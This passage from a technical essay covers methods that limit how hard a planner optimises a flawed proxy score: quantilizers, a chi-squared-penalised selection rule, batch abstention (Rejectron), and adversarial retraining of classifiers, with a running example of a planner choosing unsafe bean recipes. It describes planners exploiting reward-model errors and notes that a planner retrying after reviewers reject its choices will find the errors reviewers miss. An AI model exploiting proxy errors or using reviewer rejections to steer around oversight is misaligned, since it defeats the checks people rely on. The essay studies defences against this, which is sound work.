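The drawback of the limit is the half-hour difference between 67 and 97 minutes. According to *When to Use Quantilization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any method that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. That is why the quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-1,000. The essay also warns against instead giving common options a bonus and then choosing the option with the highest total. A planner that does this always picks the same option, so if that option is in B, it chooses wrongly every time.

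The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution D is. If 1% of random plans did serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could do serious harm every time. The essay's case for trusting D is that people may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but they ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for most kitchens, but it fails in those where everyone believes slow cookers make beans safe.

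D also has to contain good enough options. Suppose only one random plan in a million achieves some difficult task. To succeed reliably, the quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million. ε/q would then be 10, which is no limit. The essay also requires that the effects the score leaves out not be much better than they appear, though they may be much worse. If some slow dishes supply a nutrient that nobody has recorded, a planner that favours quick recipes will stop serving them. When unrecorded effects can be extremely good or extremely bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

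Plans with many steps are harder to limit. If a system quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 1/2, it can make a complete plan about a million times as likely as it is under D. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to decisions in which each action affects what the agent faces next. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the link to quantilizing repeated decisions assumes that the costs are independent.

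### Penalising chi-squared divergence

A quantilizer treats everything above its cut-off alike. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a rule that still favours higher scores. It picks output x with probability

$$\pi(x)=D(x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score, β sets how cautious the system is, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions, this one has the highest average score after a penalty proportional to β times its chi-squared divergence from D.

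To draw from it, the algorithm samples N candidates and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random draw.

If scores run from 0 to 1, no output becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it is under D. With β = 0.001, the planner therefore serves the beans at most about 1% of the time. The chance is lower if the beans score only modestly higher than other recipes. If every bean recipe scores 1 and every other recipe scores 0.9, the rule makes beans about 100 times as common, or 0.1% of dinners, however many candidates the planner draws. The more familiar KL penalty allows much larger increases. With β = 0.1, it can make an output about 22,000 times as likely, compared with about 11 times for the chi-squared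 rule.

Huang and colleagues also proved a guarantee about true reward. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on D. Choose any policy π\* to compare against, and let C be the average of π\*(x)/D(x) over that policy's choices. With a suitable β and enough candidates, the system's average true reward falls short of π\*'s by no more than a constant times

$$e\sqrt{C}.$$

In the worst case, no method that works only from samples and their scores can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Drawing extra candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the corresponding bound for best-of-n contains a term e√n, which grows with the number of candidates, n. The researchers constructed cases in which the loss does grow that way.

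Suppose the reward model gives 1 to bean recipes that deserve 0 and is right about everything else, so that e² = 0.00001. If π\* picks at random from the best 1% of recipes, C is 100 and e√C is about 0.03. The recommended β is e/√C, or about 0.0003, which limits the beans to roughly 3% of dinners. But engineers need to know e to choose β. A test on 100,000 recipes has a 37% chance of containing no bean recipe. If it contains none, the measured error and the recommended β are both zero, and the limit disappears. They would do better to use the upper bound of three errors in 100,000.

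The experiments compared the chi-squared rule with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general test (MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to unselected answers from one small language model, Phi-3-Mini, first for the chi-squared rule and then for best-of-8,192.

| Problems | OASST reward model (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | Armo (7 billion) |
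|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

On the school problems, best-of-8,192 with the smallest reward model did worse than no selection, and the chi-squared rule avoided this. In the other eleven comparisons, the reported margins of error overlap. The researchers used the best β they found but didn't choose the best n, which favours their method. They suspect that its advantage is hidden on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, because best-of-n with a well-chosen n should already be close to the best possible there. The results suggest that the rule prevents large losses from a poor reward model, but they provide little evidence about errors as rare as the beans.

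### Looking at many choices together

These limits leave some chance of error on each decision, so a system that makes many decisions may repeat an error. Suppose D consists of 100,000 equally common kinds of recipe, and unboiled beans are one of them. Among 1,000 random recipes, about five kinds come up more than once, but the chance that any kind comes up three times is only about 2%. If unboiled beans score highest whenever they are among the candidates, a planner using best-of-1,000 will serve them about ten times in 1,000 dinners. An alarm that goes off when any kind of recipe appears three times will almost certainly catch the error, even though each bean recipe looks typical.

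It will also catch many safe dinners, because the planner is supposed to favour easy recipes. In this example, about 140 kinds would appear three times or more. That still helps, because a person could label one recipe of each kind and find the beans after reading at most about 140 recipes instead of 1,000.

Looking for repeated choices would miss scattered errors. If the same probability of 0.00001 were divided among 1,000 different dangerous omissions, the ten bad dinners would probably all be different, and each would appear once, like most of the safe ones. Errors with a smaller advantage also take longer to show up. If skipping the boiling gains only 1.5 standard deviations, 1,000 dinners will include the beans 0.5 times on average, and the chance of at least three appearances is about 1.4%. The canning factory from the discussion of irreversible decisions chooses only one process, so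 it has no series of choices to examine.

The alarm also depends on how engineers group the recipes. Almost nothing repeats if every exact wording counts as a separate kind, but if all slow-cooker dinners count as one kind, the bean recipes are hard to pick out from the safe ones.

### Abstaining after seeing the batch

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a method with a guarantee. If a classifier makes any error that its abstention rule lets through, an adversary can repeat that input indefinitely. The same problem can arise without an adversary, as when scans of a new lung disease might each look "normal" but be "suspicious as a group". The system therefore needs the unlabeled inputs before it can decide which ones to reject.

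Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled training data.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled inputs.
3. Look for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible.
4. If they disagree on more than a set fraction of the batch, reject every input on which they differ, then repeat the previous step with what remains.
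5. Stop when no such classifier is left.

If the true rule is among the classifiers the algorithm can consider, it would show up in step 3. So when the algorithm stops, h can disagree with the true rule on at most the set fraction of the batch. The algorithm is fairly unlikely to reject ordinary inputs because it never rejects training inputs, and new inputs from the same distribution resemble those.

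This is disagreement-based abstention, except that a disagreement about only a handful of inputs doesn't matter. In the unit square, a system that allowed for every possible unsafe strip had to ask about every point. Rejectron needs to reject points only where a gap between labelled points holds a noticeable share of the batch. In a batch of 100,000 random points, even the widest gap would hold a few dozen at most. But if a search puts 1% of its 100,000 choices in the wrong strip, the gap around that strip will hold 1,000 points.

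The guarantee uses the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. With n labelled examples and n inputs in the batch, two rates are both at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. One is the share of the batch that the system accepts and gets wrong. The other is the share of ordinary inputs that it would reject. The result holds even if an adversary has seen the training data and the classifier before choosing the batch.

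For a single strip, d is 2. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.7%, which is too high to rule out a planner that serves beans 1% of the time. Bringing it down to 1% takes about 830,000 labelled examples and a batch of the same size. The engineers could lower the error limit to 0.5% with the original 100,000, but the system might then reject up to 14% of ordinary inputs. If the classifiers can judge each of the 100,000 kinds of recipe separately, d is at least 100,000 and the formula gives about 6, which is useless as a limit because no rate can exceed 1. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some sets of classifiers, no method can keep the average sum of the error and rejection rates below a constant multiple of √(d/n).

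In the paper's worst-case constructions, the smaller of the batch size and the number of labels limits how good the guarantee can be, so the guarantee is no use to a system that makes only one decision. Wrong labels also weaken it. If even the best available classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that both rates will be below about 3.5%. The guarantee also requires the true rule to stay the same between training and use.

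In their experiment, they trained a classifier on handwritten examples of eight lowercase letters, found one example of each letter that it misread, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each by slightly changing a single pixel. They mixed these copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. A simplified version of their method trained a second classifier to distinguish this mixed batch from the training data, and rejected whatever clearly belonged to the batch. The method had low error and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, did very well when the added letters were capitals, but it failed when they were copies of misread letters.

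That closely matches a system that keeps choosing one typical-looking mistake, and is good evidence that a batch reveals errors that single inputs don't. But each repeated error made up about 6% of the batch, six times what the beans' share would be with best-of-1,000. The other half of the test also didn't contain thousands of copies of a few good letters, as a planner's choices would. A classifier trained to separate a planner's choices from ordinary recipes would mostly learn that the planner picks easy ones.

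### Labelling what the search selects

People could also label the winners and retrain the proxy on them. If beans always win under best-of-1,000, about ten of every 1,000 winners will be bean recipes, and ten correct labels might well be enough to teach the classifier that unboiled beans are unsafe.

Whether this makes the planner safe depends on how many separate errors remain. Suppose the classifier wrongly approves 0.1% of ordinary recipes, and these outscore every safe recipe. Best-of-1,000 will then pick one of them 63% of the time. If these errors form 100 groups of equal size that score alike, 1,000 labelled winners will include about six from each group, and one round of retraining could correct nearly all the errors. If they form 100,000 tiny, unrelated groups, the same labels will cover fewer than 1% of the groups, and the planner will remain almost as dangerous as before.

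The test by Madan and colleagues looks more like the case with many groups. Adding the 20,000 errors their search had found to the 100,000 training points did nothing to stop the search from finding errors. They had expected this, because the errors came from within the training distribution and added only a little data. The errors also lay beside the boundary between the two classes, and in 100 dimensions that boundary can be slightly wrong in many directions. The beans case involves one mistake with one cause, so a few labels should help more there.

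Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had more success. Their system continued short excerpts from stories, and a classifier had to reject any new sentence that introduced a physical injury. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers retrained it on these. The contractors wrote examples unaided in the first round, and a language model paraphrased them in the next. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

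Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a new error in the original classifier and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The examples that beat the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier classifiers, so most were old weaknesses that retraining had failed to remove.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Madan and colleagues measured whether a search succeeded, while Ziegler and colleagues measured how long it took. The contractors still found errors after the retraining. If the retraining had also doubled the time Madan's search took, its success rate could still have been 100%. If errors become twice as hard to find, a planner may only have to compare twice as many options.

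It is also unclear whether retraining removed the kind of error that matters here. On 100,033 ordinary snippets, including 2,447 injuries, every version of the classifier missed two or three. That rate, two or three in 100,000, is close to that of the beans, and there were far too few errors to show whether retraining had halved it. The contractors' rewritten snippets were outside the ordinary distribution, so a novelty detector might have flagged some of them. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the low error rate to a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences with little effect on the quality of the stories. A recipe planner could probably tolerate rejecting that many safe dinners too, but a strict threshold doesn't stop an error the classifier is confident about.

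The contractors' search could also have been stronger. Many of their later examples were borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. When the researchers used the same tool, they found clearer failures that described direct injuries.

All of this requires someone who can recognise the error. Ziegler and colleagues assumed a reliable way to identify failures, even if it was impractical to use on every output, and they chose injuries partly because people can spot them without special training. A cook who knows about the toxin can spot the unboiled beans if the recipe says they are dried, but one who trusts slow cookers to make beans safe will miss them. Even an expert may find a missing instruction harder to notice than an added poison. In a process like canning, the error may show up only when a laboratory tests the finished tins.

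The planner also must not use reviewers' rejections to guide its search. If reviewers catch 90% of bean recipes, one review of the planner's final choice cuts a 1% risk to 0.1%. But if the planner discards whatever they reject and tries again, it will find the errors they can't see, as it would with an ensemble.

### An option that is too good

Arbital suggests treating an option as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the property being sought. This test needs neither a run of decisions nor a second set of labels. Suppose a family wants slow-cooked kidney beans in under five minutes of work, and the only conservative recipe that quick skips the boiling, while every other takes at least 15. The quick recipe would be exceptional, however ordinary its text, and the system could refer it to a person. Unlike a novelty detector, this test takes into account why the planner chose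 the recipe.

A safe shortcut can make the test give wrong results. Tinned beans, for example, also take under five minutes. If the conservative recipes include one with tinned beans, the dangerous recipe is no longer the only quick one, so the test misses it. If tinned beans are a new idea and nothing else is as quick, the system will flag a safe recipe.

Arbital also raises the self-reference problem that any event the system plans may be special simply because the system planned it. Barring ties, only the winner of a search scores as high as it does. If "scores at least this high" counts as a property, every winner is exceptional and the system has to ask about everything. To avoid this, someone has to decide which properties count, and Arbital offers no rule for doing so.

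The system could flag for review any recipe that ranks in the easiest 0.1% of D and choose freely from the rest. Beans that always rank first would then never be served without a review. But a planner that always took the best unflagged recipe would pick the one just below the cut-off, and if that were a different error, the planner would serve it every time.

Combining this with a quantilizer removes that weakness. Suppose the planner picks at random from recipes that are in the easiest 1% but not the easiest 0.1%. No recipe is then more than about 111 times as likely as it is under D, so an error with a probability of 0.00001 under D has at most about a 0.11% chance of being served, and no chance if it always outscores everything else. On the bell curve used above, the average saving is about 52 minutes, versus 53 for an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.01. The planner would need a person's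 approval for any recipe in the easiest 0.1%, including the best safe ones.
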